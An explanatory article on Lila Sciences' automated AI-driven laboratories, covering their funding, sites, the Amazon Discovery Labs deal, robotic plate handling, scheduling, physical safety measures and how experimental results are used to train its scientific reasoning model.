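# Lila Sciences' AI Science Factories and the Design of Autonomous Laboratories

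## What an AI Science Factory is and where Lila is building them

Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds automated laboratories, which it calls AI Science Factories, for biology, chemistry and materials science. AI models propose experiments, robots and instruments do most of the physical work, and the results are used to choose the next experiments and train the models. In *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Lila's co-founder and chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn (2025), described the factories as facilities that "close the loop between reasoning and real-world verification".

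An AI Science Factory is a kind of self-driving laboratory, meaning an automated laboratory in which an algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. Such laboratories existed before Lila. Lila says it wants to build a single platform of AI, software and robots that can work on medicines, catalysts, metals and thin films, and that can eventually carry out every step of the scientific method. Most public information about the factories comes from Lila, its landlord and its business partners, and much of it concerns plans.

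### From one experiment to the next

A wet lab is a laboratory that handles physical samples such as liquids, cells and chemicals. Much of the work is repetitive. Someone measures out ingredients, mixes them, heats or incubates the mixture, puts it into an instrument and writes down the reading. With automation, machines do these steps. In a closed loop, an algorithm also chooses the experiments. It proposes one, machines run it and measure the result, and the algorithm uses that result to choose the next.

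Suppose a chemist wants a coating that seals paper packaging at a low temperature. The recipe has three ingredients, each at one of ten concentrations, so there are 1,000 possible recipes. The laboratory prepares samples in 96-well microplates, which are flat plates with small wells. On each plate, eight wells hold a familiar coating as a reference, so 88 remain for new recipes.

The chemist begins by stating the goal and the limits, such as which ingredients are safe and affordable. A model then proposes 88 recipes. Software turns each one into machine instructions that specify volumes, mixing order, temperatures, waiting times and instrument settings. Robots fill the wells, heat the plate and move it to an instrument, which measures a property that stands in for the strength of a real seal. If the eight reference wells give abnormal readings, something went wrong with the plate and the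 software should discard it. Otherwise the readings go back to the model with the recipes that produced them. Failed recipes are useful too, because a cluster of them is a reason to avoid similar ones. To complete the round, the model revises its predictions and proposes the next 88 recipes.

A robot with no AI could make all 1,000 coatings on twelve plates by working through a list. The experiment would be highly automated, but the results from the first plate wouldn't affect what the robot made on the second. The closed loop might find a good recipe on the third or fourth plate and make the rest unnecessary. It might also do worse than the list if the model's poor early predictions lead it to test unpromising recipes. With six ingredients instead of three, there are a million recipes, which would fill more than 11,000 plates. Testing them all is no longer practical, so choosing recipes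 well matters more than pipetting fast.

An algorithm can also choose the experiments while a technician with a pipette carries them out. This still closes the loop, but slowly. It therefore helps to ask separately who handles the samples, who picks the experiments and who sets the goal in any laboratory that its builders call autonomous. In Lila's work for Amazon, according to *亞馬遜擬投1億美元 AI機器人找材料*, a Taiwanese news report (范, 2026), Amazon's scientists pose the problems, AI designs the experiments and robots perform them. The researchers still set the goals and check the results.

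Throughput, the number of samples or experiments completed in a given time, is a poor measure of how often a laboratory has used its results to correct its plan. If it runs ten plates one after another, the model can revise the plan nine times, while running all ten at once is much faster but leaves no chance to revise between plates. The slowest measurement also limits the number of rounds, even with robots. If a coating has to age for a month before anyone can judge it, the laboratory gets about twelve rounds a year, however quickly it prepares the samples.

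Lila's main figure for its own activity comes from a September 2025 post by von Maltzahn, who wrote that the company's first AI Science Factory had closed the loop across "hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments". He did not define an experiment or say how many rounds there were. If each well counts as one experiment, 100,000 experiments would fit on about 1,040 plates of 96 wells, or about 260 of the common 384-well plates. That would be a substantial amount of laboratory work, though less than the raw count might suggest, and the figure doesn't show how many decisions the models made.

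### Origin and funding

Lila came out of Flagship Pioneering, a Cambridge firm that creates biotechnology companies and invests in them. Contrary Research's *Lila Sciences* dates the company to 2023 and lists seven founders. The founders include von Maltzahn, who was a general partner at Flagship and had already co-founded ten companies, and Noubar Afeyan, who became Lila's chairman.

Lila worked out of public view until March 2025, when it emerged with $200 million in seed funding, as Bloomberg reported in *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). That September it raised another $235 million at a valuation of roughly $1.23 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Braidwell and Collective Global. In October it extended the round by $115 million from investors including the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia. The extension brought the total raised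 since the company's founding to $550 million and its valuation to more than $1.3 billion, as Hu reported in *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Lila raised the money to build more factories and open its platform to customers.

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Lila was seeking a much larger sum, about $2 billion. The valuation before the new money would be about $8.5 billion, more than six times the figure of eight months earlier. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and Nvidia's venture arm were to anchor the round. That month, the investment research firm Sacra noted in *Lila Sciences* that the terms were not final.

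The round does not appear to have closed. *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Lila was still in talks at the beginning of December 2026 to raise money at a much higher valuation. The firm figure for what investors have put in is therefore $550 million, while Lila still hopes to raise the $2 billion.

### The Boston-area sites and the planned hubs

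In autumn 2025, Lila had its headquarters at 140 First Street in East Cambridge and was already running its first AI Science Factory. Von Maltzahn's September post doesn't give the factory's address.

In October 2025 the property developer IQHQ announced that Lila had leased 244,000 square feet (about 22,700 square metres) at Alewife Park in West Cambridge. The lease covers space that was ready for a tenant and an entire new laboratory building, which IQHQ said would support Lila's long-term growth. Adams, in *Alewife Park Lands 246K SF AI Startup*, gave the area as 246,500 square feet and the address as 1 and 5 Alewife Park. A Lila spokesperson told Adams that the company would move its headquarters there in 2026.

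Lila was renting in a weak market, where a company with new funding could find a large site without having to build one. IQHQ had bought the 26-acre campus in 2020 for $125 million to redevelop it as laboratory space, but demand from biotechnology companies then fell. Adams reported that more than 45% of the laboratory space in West Cambridge was vacant at the end of the third quarter, compared with about 17% in East Cambridge.

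Floor area is a poor guide to laboratory capacity. The 244,000 square feet may include offices, corridors, storage and plant rooms as well as laboratories, and IQHQ gave no breakdown. Even if the laboratory area were known, the number of experiments would depend on how many instruments Lila installs, how many hours a day they run and how long each measurement takes.

The Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for December 11 lists a presentation by "Lila Biosciences" about a proposed facility on the third floor of 1 Alewife Park. The name differs slightly from Lila Sciences, but Lila had just leased space at that address. The applicants wanted a permit for work at BSL-2, the second of four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Level 2 covers microbes and other biological material that pose a moderate hazard to people, such as the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Staff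 need specific training, access is restricted during work, and procedures that could create splashes or airborne droplets normally take place inside a ventilated safety cabinet.

The request for a biosafety permit suggests that Lila has serious plans for biology at the site, but it does not show how much of the work Lila will automate. The agenda does not give the committee's decision. The request also covers only one floor, and much of Lila's materials research, such as work on metals or catalysts, would not need a biosafety permit, so the request cannot show how Lila intends to divide the campus between fields.

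The evidence for Alewife Park is a signed lease, a planned date for moving the headquarters and an application to do biological work. This shows more than an aspiration, but it does not establish that Lila has moved or that a factory there is running experiments. In September 2025 von Maltzahn wrote that Lila was opening new hubs in Boston, San Francisco and London, which would house teams and AI Science Factories, each for distinct scientific domains. Alewife Park fits the description of the Boston hub. The evidence for San Francisco and London is thinner. The post gives no address, size or opening date for either, so they are best treated as announced plans.

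### How outside organizations use the factories

Lila intends its laboratories for customers' research as well as its own. In *Start with the Mind. Scale with the System*, Lila offers to have its scientists work on a customer's problem, or to give the customer's own scientists access to Lila Iris, its scientific reasoning model. Customers who also want physical experiments can pay for access to the AI Science Factories. Lila advertises this access as available on demand, at whatever scale a research program requires, and without the cost of building a laboratory.

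Lila's offer resembles cloud computing, in which companies rent servers by the hour instead of buying them. The comparison works best for experiments that the factory is already equipped to run. A rented server can run almost any program, but an unfamiliar experiment may first require installing an instrument, automating a procedure or conducting a safety review. The offer does not include prices, turnaround times or a list of available experiments, which a customer would need to compare it with an ordinary contract laboratory.

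Lila's public description of its service does not make clear whether results from one customer's experiments improve the models that other customers use. Lila tells customers that they keep control of their research processes and data, and it also promises them a "proprietary learning loop that compounds with every experiment". If that loop benefits only the customer's own project, paid work brings Lila revenue but does little for its general models. If the results also improve models that other customers use, a drugmaker could end up helping its competitors. The arrangement could well differ between contracts.

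### Amazon Discovery Labs

On December 1, 2026, at the annual conference of its cloud business, AWS, Amazon announced Amazon Discovery Labs, a program in which its research teams will use Lila's AI and robotic laboratories. Amazon committed up to $100 million, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), which credits Amazon as its source. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026) that the money is payment for using Lila's platform, so it is separate from the $550 million from investors. Lila also pays AWS, its main cloud provider.

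Amazon chose four problems to start with:

- cooling for data centers that uses less energy, for which the teams will look for better and safer liquid coolants
- lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, with new catalysts that turn plant-based and other biological raw materials into fuel
- heat-sealable coatings for packaging that contains no plastic
- tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers

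范 counted nine research projects in the first group, so some of the problems evidently have more than one project.

Under the program, Amazon counts a material as a discovery only once it works in the real world, which is an unusually demanding standard. Materials often pass a laboratory test and then fail in use because they cost too much, wear out or are hard to make in large quantities. Amazon's published example is a coolant that must stay stable at the scale of a full data center.

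Such a test is valuable partly because Lila cannot pass it just by running many experiments. It is also hard to fit into a fast loop, because robots can measure small samples of many coolants quickly, but a trial in a working data center is slow and expensive, and only a few candidates will reach one. The fast rounds will have to rely on small-scale measurements to predict large-scale behaviour, and the program's success depends heavily on whether those predictions are accurate. Kommy Weldemariam, chief scientist for sustainability at Amazon, said that discovery, testing and confirmation would all happen "in one workflow". Faisal noted that Amazon has not said when it expects the first results. The announcement also does not specify the real-world tests for the other three problems.

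Amazon will own all discoveries and intellectual property from the program, according to an AWS executive cited by 中财网 in *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026). Faisal, summarizing Reuters, wrote that Amazon will own the discoveries "through a perpetual licence". The two descriptions do not quite match, because a licence ordinarily gives someone permission to use what another party owns. If Lila owned a patent and licensed it to Amazon, it might be able to offer the same material to others, depending on the terms. The reports also do not make clear whether Lila may train its models on the measurements from Amazon's experiments, even if Amazon owns every resulting material.

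AWS is designing the system so that other companies can use it, and plans to open it to drugmakers and to chemical, energy and materials companies in the second half of 2027. These companies would run Lila's technology inside their own AWS accounts. According to 范, the system will keep the data of different research teams separate. AWS can add computing power for new customers fairly easily, but the experiments will still need benches, robots and instruments, so the number of customers Lila can serve in 2027 depends on how much laboratory capacity it has by then.

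## How samples, robots and instruments work together

Most samples in Lila's laboratory travel in microplates. Andy Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, described how a plate moves through the lab in *Can AI Accelerate Science?* (2025), an episode of NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a medical AI podcast he co-hosts. The plate rides on a planar motor, a flat magnetic track over which carriers levitate and move. Instruments stand on benches beside the track. When the plate reaches the right bench, a robot arm lifts it off the track and puts it into the instrument. When the instrument finishes, the arm returns the plate to the track, which carries it to its next stop.

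Cradle's *SLAS 2025*, a software company's report from a laboratory automation conference, describes one commercial planar motor. Electromagnetic tiles snap together to form a surface, and carriers that hold plates float above it. The system can move each carrier separately and also spin or tilt it. Carriers can go around a stalled plate, which on a simple conveyor belt would hold up everything behind it. Beam did not say who makes Lila's motor.

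StationLM's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026) gives a transcript of a July 2026 podcast interview with Beam and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, Lila's chief scientific officer for physical sciences. They showed a video in which one machine dispenses liquid into a plate, another seals it with a sticker, and a robot arm passes it along. When the track gets congested, some plates have to wait until it clears.

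Many machines can share the track because microplates have a standard footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres. Some materials samples are too big for the wells, so Lila carries them on a holder with the same outer shape, which fits about 12 samples instead of 96.

### The PCI bus comparison

Beam compares the track to a PCI bus, the connections on a computer's main circuit board that let people add graphics cards and other devices without redesigning the computer. The track carries plates between instruments much as the bus carries data between devices. Beam also describes the laboratory as a graph, in which each instrument is a point and a line joins two points if a plate can travel between them. An experiment is a route through the graph, so Lila can set up many new experiments by changing the route without moving the equipment.

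The comparison works better for the plates than for the software. A PCI card identifies itself to the computer in a standard format, but laboratory instruments from different makers often use different commands. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common protocol for AI agents that control instruments. It cites the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, where engineers had to write adapters by hand for 16 types of device. Connecting five AI systems to 40 instruments takes 200 adapters if each pair needs its own, but only 45 with a shared protocol, because each system and each instrument then needs just one. Zhu and colleagues have published a design but have not yet tested it in a laboratory.

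Lila also wants to standardize how AI agents communicate with instruments, according to the company's *LILA’s ADVANCED AI*. Beam said Lila can already replace one liquid-handling machine with another very quickly. Connecting an unfamiliar instrument is harder, and he compared it to installing a printer from a floppy disk in the early days of home computing. He hopes that in two years connecting one will take 30 minutes instead of 30 days.

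This hope has some outside support. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents build a control interface for a robot arm and develop the steps for making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The resulting experiment filled 96 wells in 19 robotic stages. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans, and one experiment is weak evidence of how long a typical commercial instrument would take to connect.

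### From a plan to machine instructions

Lila's model uses instruments the same way it uses software tools. It sends a request through an API (application programming interface), a defined set of commands that one program can send to another. A driver, the software that controls a particular device, translates the request into commands for that machine, and the model then receives the result.

Lila has written many of these drivers itself, along with some firmware, the software inside the instruments. Beam complained that many laboratory machines come with a tablet on the side for entering commands, and that their makers sometimes deliberately stop them from communicating with other equipment. He joked about how many warranties Lila has voided.

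Some machines still run Windows 95. Lila automated one of them with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Beam did not describe the steps, but such a model generally looks at a picture of the screen, finds the right button or text box, sends a click or keystroke, and then checks the next picture. Lila also had a robot press an iPad attached to an instrument. Screen control can automate a machine that has no other usable connection, but it is more fragile than a good driver. A driver can report a failed command with an error code, while a model has to detect the warning on the screen and read it correctly. Beam gave no error rate for screen control.

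When several experiments need the same instruments, software must also decide which goes first. Beam compared this to Slurm, a program that shares a computing cluster among waiting jobs. Plates are harder to schedule than computing jobs, which can usually wait overnight without harm. Liquids evaporate and cells die while a plate waits, and a plate that needs exactly 30 minutes of heating cannot stay in the heater for two hours because the next instrument is busy. The scheduler has to find a timetable that meets all these limits, which gets harder with every added instrument. Gómez-Bombarelli described scheduling for a factory the size of a data center as a problem Lila has yet to solve.

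A Lila job advertisement requires experience with commercial schedulers such as Overlord, Cellario and Green Button Go. Lila may therefore use commercial software for part of this work, though the advertisement does not specify which product. Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli have described the track, the custom drivers and the general idea of the queue. Lila has not disclosed its command format, its scheduling method, how many instruments it has connected or how often a job finishes without help.

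### The slowest station sets the pace

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every plate in an experiment must pass through a liquid handler that can fill 20 plates an hour, a heater that can process 12, and a measuring instrument that can read 4. The line can finish only 4 plates an hour. If the first two stations run at full speed, 8 more plates pile up every hour in front of the heater and another 8 in front of the measuring instrument. A faster liquid handler would only make the first pile grow faster.

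A second measuring instrument doubles the output to 8 plates an hour. A third raises it to 12, but a fourth adds nothing, because the heater is now the slowest station. The extra instruments don't get any single plate through sooner. If each machine handles one plate at a time, a plate still needs 3 minutes for filling, 5 for heating and 15 for measuring, a total of 23 minutes plus travel and waiting. Shortening those 23 minutes requires faster measuring, filling or heating.

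### Making thin films and measuring gas uptake

Lila has tried to speed up both making and measuring materials. One of its main machines for making them is a magnetron sputtering machine. Inside a vacuum chamber, charged gas particles knock atoms off solid sources, and the atoms settle as a very thin film. Lila's machine has three or four sources, so it can mix several elements in different proportions and use very little of each. Lila tests the films for mechanical strength, corrosion resistance and performance as catalysts.

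MIT Technology Review saw the AI-directed machine for a December 2025 article on automated materials laboratories. MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025), a university notice about the article, shows Gómez-Bombarelli and two colleagues examining thin-film samples before the samples go to structural and functional tests. Making the film is therefore only one stage of the experiment, and the later tests could easily take longer.

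Gómez-Bombarelli's main example of a faster measurement is for gas sorption, the uptake of gas by a solid. Chemists measure it in porous materials such as metal-organic frameworks, which may be able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. In the usual method, a chemist puts a known amount of gas into a closed chamber with the sample, waits, and reads the pressure. The fall in pressure shows how much gas the sample has taken up. The chemist then adds more gas and repeats this at a higher pressure. The full process takes about a day per sample, and running many samples side by side is hard because each needs its own gas supply.

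Lila built an instrument that measures a different property, which Gómez-Bombarelli said indicates what the pressure reading would have been. It can test a 96-well plate of materials in about an hour. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, the podcast's notes to the interview, puts the speedup at roughly 2,500 times. That is roughly consistent with the time needed to test 96 samples at a day each, which is 2,304 hours. Testing the samples together accounts for a factor of 96, and cutting the test from a day to an hour accounts for the remaining factor of about 24, so a chemist with a single sample would get the answer about 24 times sooner.

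Gómez-Bombarelli did not name the new property or say how much accuracy Lila gave up, if any. Lila would need to test the same materials both ways to find out. Some loss might be acceptable, because a rough measurement can still identify the best candidates for a slower test. A measurement that consistently underrated one type of material would do more damage, because the model would learn to avoid that type and might never select a sample for the slower test that would reveal the mistake.

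### The work that people still do

Beam says that Lila values flexibility more than raw throughput. He wants the model to be able to design an experiment that nobody at Lila has thought of, run it and learn from the result. A production line that repeats one test very quickly would not suit that aim. Throughput still matters to the company. Lila's job advertisement *Staff / Principal Automated Systems Engineer* lists building "scalable, high-throughput automated workcells" as part of the work.

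The preference for flexibility also helps explain why Lila leaves some steps to people. Beam gives the example of uncapping a test tube, which is hard for a robot but takes a person a fraction of a second. If Lila waited until it had automated every such step, it could run far fewer kinds of experiment. So when the model sends a request, either a robot or a person may carry it out. People also move some samples by hand, because Lila has not yet connected every instrument to the track. Gómez-Bombarelli expects that people will continue to do some of this physical work.

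The arrangement is sensible, but it complicates Lila's description of its laboratories as "autonomous" in *What is Lila?*. An overnight run, for example, may have to stop at the first step that needs a person if no one is on shift. In July 2026 Beam said that Lila was not yet doing fully open-ended experimentation, which remains its goal.

The choice of experiments may be changing faster than the handling of samples. Gómez-Bombarelli said that people had approved the AI's decisions until about three months before the interview. Since then, he said, some suggestions that looked odd to the staff had worked surprisingly well, and they had become more willing to try such suggestions. He did not say which decisions still need approval. Lila also hasn't published what share of the steps people perform or how long the laboratory can run unattended, and either figure would help outsiders judge how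 autonomous it is.

### Spills, misplaced plates and benches built for people

Beam said in 2025 that liquid sloshes in a moving plate, which can leave the plate slightly out of position when the robot arm comes to pick it up. He counted this among thousands of small practical problems that Lila was working through. The duties in another Lila Sciences job advertisement, *Robotics Engineer I/II*, include fixing calibration drift, mechanical wear and software timing faults.

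Misplaced plates are a common problem elsewhere too. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, attributes roughly 80% of the errors associated with its robot arm to misplaced labware. Automata sells software that handles such errors, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but the figure fits Beam's description. Errors that stop the machine are easy to notice, but Recursion's *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* describes a worse kind, in which slightly misaligned plates cause a dispensing machine to miss the wells and carry on. Scientists at Recursion, a drug discovery company, find out a week later that 20–30% of the wells are unusable. In a closed loop, a model could treat those empty wells as failed recipes and plan the next round around them.

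Lila has some defence against this. Beam said the company records conditions such as room humidity, which can help explain a strange result, and can quickly repeat an experiment. Neither measure guarantees that anyone will suspect the result.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, published in 2026, describes breakdowns at the A-Lab. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots can't always recover by themselves, so a sleeping graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. Lila has not published breakdown rates or repair times, so there is no way to tell whether its labs have fewer interruptions at night.

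Some of the difficulty comes from Lila's benches, which are about chest high because people need to reach the instruments to refill and repair them. Beam would like future laboratories to resemble data centers, with instruments packed closely together and stacked vertically. That would fit more experiments into a building but could make a jammed plate harder to reach, though Beam's plan leaves some room for people to service the machines. Lila also plans to use mobile robots for some of the transport at its new Alewife site, which Beam described as 100,000 square feet. In July 2026 he could show only a computer rendering of the site.

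### Physical safety

An AI model that controls laboratory equipment can cause physical harm by mistake. Gómez-Bombarelli was concerned that Lila's model might make an instrument overflow or combine chemicals that should stay apart, and he said Lila needs a layer of chemical health and safety checks for this reason. He was less concerned that the model would unexpectedly propose an extremely toxic chemical, which he thought unlikely. He also said Lila has a dedicated AI safety team.

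Lila can also limit the information the model has about the laboratory. A model designing an antibody, for example, does not need information about the laboratory's gas canisters. Leaving equipment off the model's list of tools makes the model much less likely to misuse it. Lila keeps some materials equipment apart from the rest because it gives off hazardous fumes. Beam said the company also relies on ordinary laboratory safety rules, including biosafety levels. According to Lila Sciences' *Robotics Controls Engineer I-II*, the engineers who write drivers help set safety requirements for remotely operated devices.

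Gómez-Bombarelli said that staff "push the red button" when the AI suggests something very wrong. He may have meant a real emergency stop or only that people can reject a bad idea. Under Zhu and colleagues' more precise protocol, a human operator would have to approve each hazardous or irreversible step, with its exact settings, before it began. If the AI then changed the temperature or the dose, the approval would no longer be valid.

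Lila has not disclosed which materials and protocols it forbids, which steps need a person's approval, who can stop a run or what happens to the samples when someone does. It has also published no record of accidents or near misses. Gómez-Bombarelli said in July that Lila did not have to worry about malicious users at that point, because its own employees were using the platform. That reasoning will be weaker once AWS opens the system to other companies.

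## How experiments are chosen and turned into training data

Lila treats its AI model as its most valuable product and the laboratory as a source of data for training it. In the July 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Beam contrasted this with the usual biotechnology company, which develops its technology until it has a promising drug and then puts all its resources into a clinical trial. Lila does not plan to run trials. It wants to hand drugs and materials to partners and keep improving the model, so its plans depend on whether experiments are good training data.

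### Why Lila wants more than published text

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), Beam wrote that AI developers have largely used up this text and that science can supply more data.

He had argued on NEJM AI Grand Rounds that the scientific literature is a record of a debate. Researchers have reasons to present their findings favourably and to play down results that don't fit. A model that has read every paper can list the hypotheses that agree with the published evidence, but there are often several, and further reading may not show which is right. Choosing between them requires either strong assumptions or an experiment.

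Beam's academic work provides an example. A 2003 trial had found that a hormone drug, later sold as Makena, helped prevent premature birth. Beam and his colleagues used American insurance records to imitate a new trial and found essentially no benefit. Their analysis needed assumptions, because women who receive a drug may differ from other women in ways that insurance records miss. A second real trial then failed to show a benefit, and the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval. The trial was stronger evidence, as Beam's argument would suggest, but the analysis of existing data had already reached the same answer.

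Lila concludes that a laboratory can supply training data that the internet cannot. This is convincing for questions that nobody has tested, but it is a weaker guide to how much a typical experiment will teach a model, since many experiments only confirm what the model already predicted. Beam accepts this and has said that Lila does not want to keep producing one kind of data, such as DNA sequences, once the model has little left to learn from it.

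### Reinforcement learning with a laboratory as verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by raising the probability of outputs that earn a higher score. The score comes from a verifier, which can be a proof checker for mathematics or a set of tests for code. Lila Sciences' *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* argues that most of science is hard to verify in this way, and that the AI Science Factories can supply the missing verification by running real experiments.

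In its simplest form, the training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, such as finding a coating that seals at a low temperature, and y is the model's response, such as a recipe. The verifier's score for that response is r(x, y). The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which determine how likely the model is to give each response. E means the average over the problems and the responses the model might give, so J(θ) is the average score of a model with those weights.

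Lila has not published its training algorithm. One common method compares several responses to the same problem. In a generic example with invented numbers, a model proposes four coatings, and a laboratory makes each one and measures the strength of its seal. The average strength is 4.

| Recipe | Measured strength | Difference from average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | much less likely |
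| B | 5 | +1 | slightly more likely |
| C | 3 | −1 | slightly less likely |
| D | 6 | +2 | much more likely |

Training adjusts the weights so that recipes like B and D become more likely and recipes like A and C less likely. It compares each recipe with the group average because a strength of 5 might be excellent for one problem and poor for another.

Failures contribute as much to this update as successes. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) first trained AI agents only on their own successful attempts and got small gains. It then used reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts, on simulated laboratory tasks in which an agent analyses data and a verifier checks its decisions.

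A result can also influence the next experiment without training. Lila's model can use an instrument partway through its reasoning, read the result and propose a better recipe without changing its weights. Bayesian optimization, which weighs a predicted result against its uncertainty, likewise improves one search at a time. Training changes the weights, so what the model learns from coatings might also help it with adhesives.

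### How laboratory scores differ from those in mathematics and code

A computer can check a short program almost instantly and at almost no cost. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratory feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test gives only part of the answer. Scientific software can also be too slow to use during training. *SCI-PRM* (2026) notes that running a protein-folding simulation at every training step is impractical, and proposes a second model that scores the reasoning and tool use without running the tools.

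Measurement noise can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose coatings B and C both have a true strength of 4, but the instrument reads B too high and C too low. The model would learn to prefer B even though it is no stronger. Averaging four measurements of each recipe would halve the typical random error but use four times as many wells.

Sparse feedback causes a different problem. If all four coatings fail and score zero, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the batch. Trial and error can still work if the model can make enough attempts. In an early experiment for *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), a model started with no correct answers on retrosynthesis (working out how to make a given molecule) but eventually produced some. A computer can make many wrong attempts quickly, but a laboratory that takes days over each batch cannot.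 The researchers sped up learning in their main model, ether0, by first training it on examples of successful reasoning. Lila also gives its model a head start by building on an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its weights) already trained on much of the scientific literature.

A high-scoring material may not be useful. Gómez-Bombarelli said that in chemistry and materials science, only discoveries that people can make at scale end up mattering. Lila tries to rule out impractical materials early with an AI agent that estimates costs from the first experiments onward. Lila has also used one recipe for quantum dots at volumes from a few millilitres to almost a litre, which is encouraging for a laboratory, though a factory would need far larger volumes.

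### Quick rounds and large screens

If each round of experiments takes one day, a laboratory can complete 28 rounds in 28 days, and the model can revise its plan 27 times between rounds. If each round takes seven days, the laboratory can complete only four in the same period, and the model can revise its plan three times.

For example, suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a coating seals and can test 28 samples in four weeks. If the chemist tests one a day, always in the middle of the remaining range, each result halves the range. If the chemist instead tests seven evenly spaced temperatures each week, each round cuts the range to an eighth, so after four weeks it is 8⁴ = 4,096 times narrower. The daily schedule reaches the same precision after 12 days and 12 samples, because 2¹² is also 4,096. This advantage depends on accurate readings, because one wrong result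 early on would send the rest of the daily search into the wrong part of the range.

This is roughly why Beam said that Lila cares more about progress from round to round than about a broad, noisy screen, in which a laboratory tests a huge number of candidates at once. When the model has learned almost nothing about a subject, its early guesses would be little better than random, so Lila may begin with a large, slow screen. Once the model is reasonably competent, Lila strongly prefers quick rounds.

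Lila also favors pooled experiments, which avoid some of this trade-off. In a pooled experiment, thousands or even billions of variants share a container, and a single test identifies the best ones. Few materials experiments work this way, and biology also limits how fast experiments can run. Beam noted that nobody can make a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, work faster. Lila therefore judges speed partly against what is normal in each field, and would count a four-day round as a great improvement where other laboratories take a month.

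The mixture of fast and slow experiments also complicates training. One approach is to wait for enough results before updating the model. Beam thinks it is more efficient to train several expert models in parallel, each at its own pace, and then transfer what they have learned into a central model. The computing is still wasteful. He said that graphics chips typically run at only 5–6% of their theoretical capacity during reinforcement learning.

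### What the 10 trillion tokens are

Lila's training data includes more than 10 trillion scientific tokens, all experimentally validated, according to Latent Space's notes to the July interview. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. For comparison, Beam said developers use 15 to 30 trillion tokens of text for a model's initial training.

Lila's tokens come from reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Beam described these traces as a mixture of English, requests to tools and experimental results. A trace about the coating might start with what the model knows about the ingredients, followed by a prediction from a simulation, the recipe, the instructions for the robots and the measured strength of the seal. Beam thinks the internet contains almost no such traces, and said that training on them improves a model immediately. Published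 papers also combine reasoning with results, but scientists usually write them after the results are in and leave out most of the failures.

The number of tokens is a poor measure of the number of experiments. If the average trace were 10,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, 10 trillion tokens would make a billion traces. In September 2025, von Maltzahn said Lila had run hundreds of thousands of experiments. Even if Lila had reached ten million by the following July, there would be 100 traces per experiment.

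Lila's training data could quite possibly be close to the internet in size, because a model can attempt one problem many times and Lila can score every attempt against the same stored measurement. Beam said that Lila sometimes judges an answer by an experiment it has already done. Reusing results is a sensible way to get more out of expensive data, but the hundredth attempt at a problem adds much less new information about nature than the first, so the data may be much less varied than the internet.

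Beam's description of the data has also changed. In January 2026 he wrote of "trillions of scientific reasoning and data tokens", ranging from genetic sequences to catalyst compositions. In July he said that the 10 trillion tokens were reasoning tokens, and that Lila had not reached that total simply by downloading DNA and protein databases. The two statements may refer to different collections, or Lila may have changed how it counts tokens.

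Lila has not said how many separate experiments the tokens come from, how many traces are near-duplicates, or what share of the traces it checked with a physical measurement instead of a simulation. Some of this may become clearer if Lila releases part of its test suite as planned. The suite has about a thousand scientific problems with ways of scoring the answers, and Beam said the release would probably include some training data.

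### Does breadth beat specialization?

Lila trains one model across biology, chemistry and materials science because it expects lessons from one field to help in another. Beam said that this general model often beats specialist reasoning models, even after accounting for the amount of data. Lila still uses specialist models for tasks other than reasoning. According to Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit*, its agents call on outside models to predict protein structures, for example.

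Gómez-Bombarelli's best example is a model that learned chemistry from small-molecule drug discovery and could apply it to metal-organic frameworks. This is plausible because the frameworks consist of metal atoms joined by organic molecules, and much of what chemists know about organic molecules in drugs also applies there. But because the two subjects are closely related, this success is weak evidence that data on proteins would help a model design a metal alloy.

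Lila has not published the comparison. A good test would start with two copies of the same model and train only one on drug chemistry. Both would then receive the same framework data and the same amount of computing, and predict the properties of frameworks in neither model's training data. Without such a test, it is hard to separate transfer from other explanations. For example, the open-weight model's training data probably included text about these frameworks before Lila trained it further. Beam also said that new research programs have become faster as the platform has matured, but better instruments and software could also explain that.

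Transfer matters commercially because a company that already has the data to train a drug discovery model may not need the model. Sri Kosuri of the biotechnology company Octant Bio raised this objection, and one of the interviewers put it to Beam. Beam conceded the point for a company that works in one narrow field, but replied that a general model needs less data in each new field, and perhaps none in a field very close to one it was trained on. He compared this to coding assistants, which turned out better because their training also included poetry and recipes.

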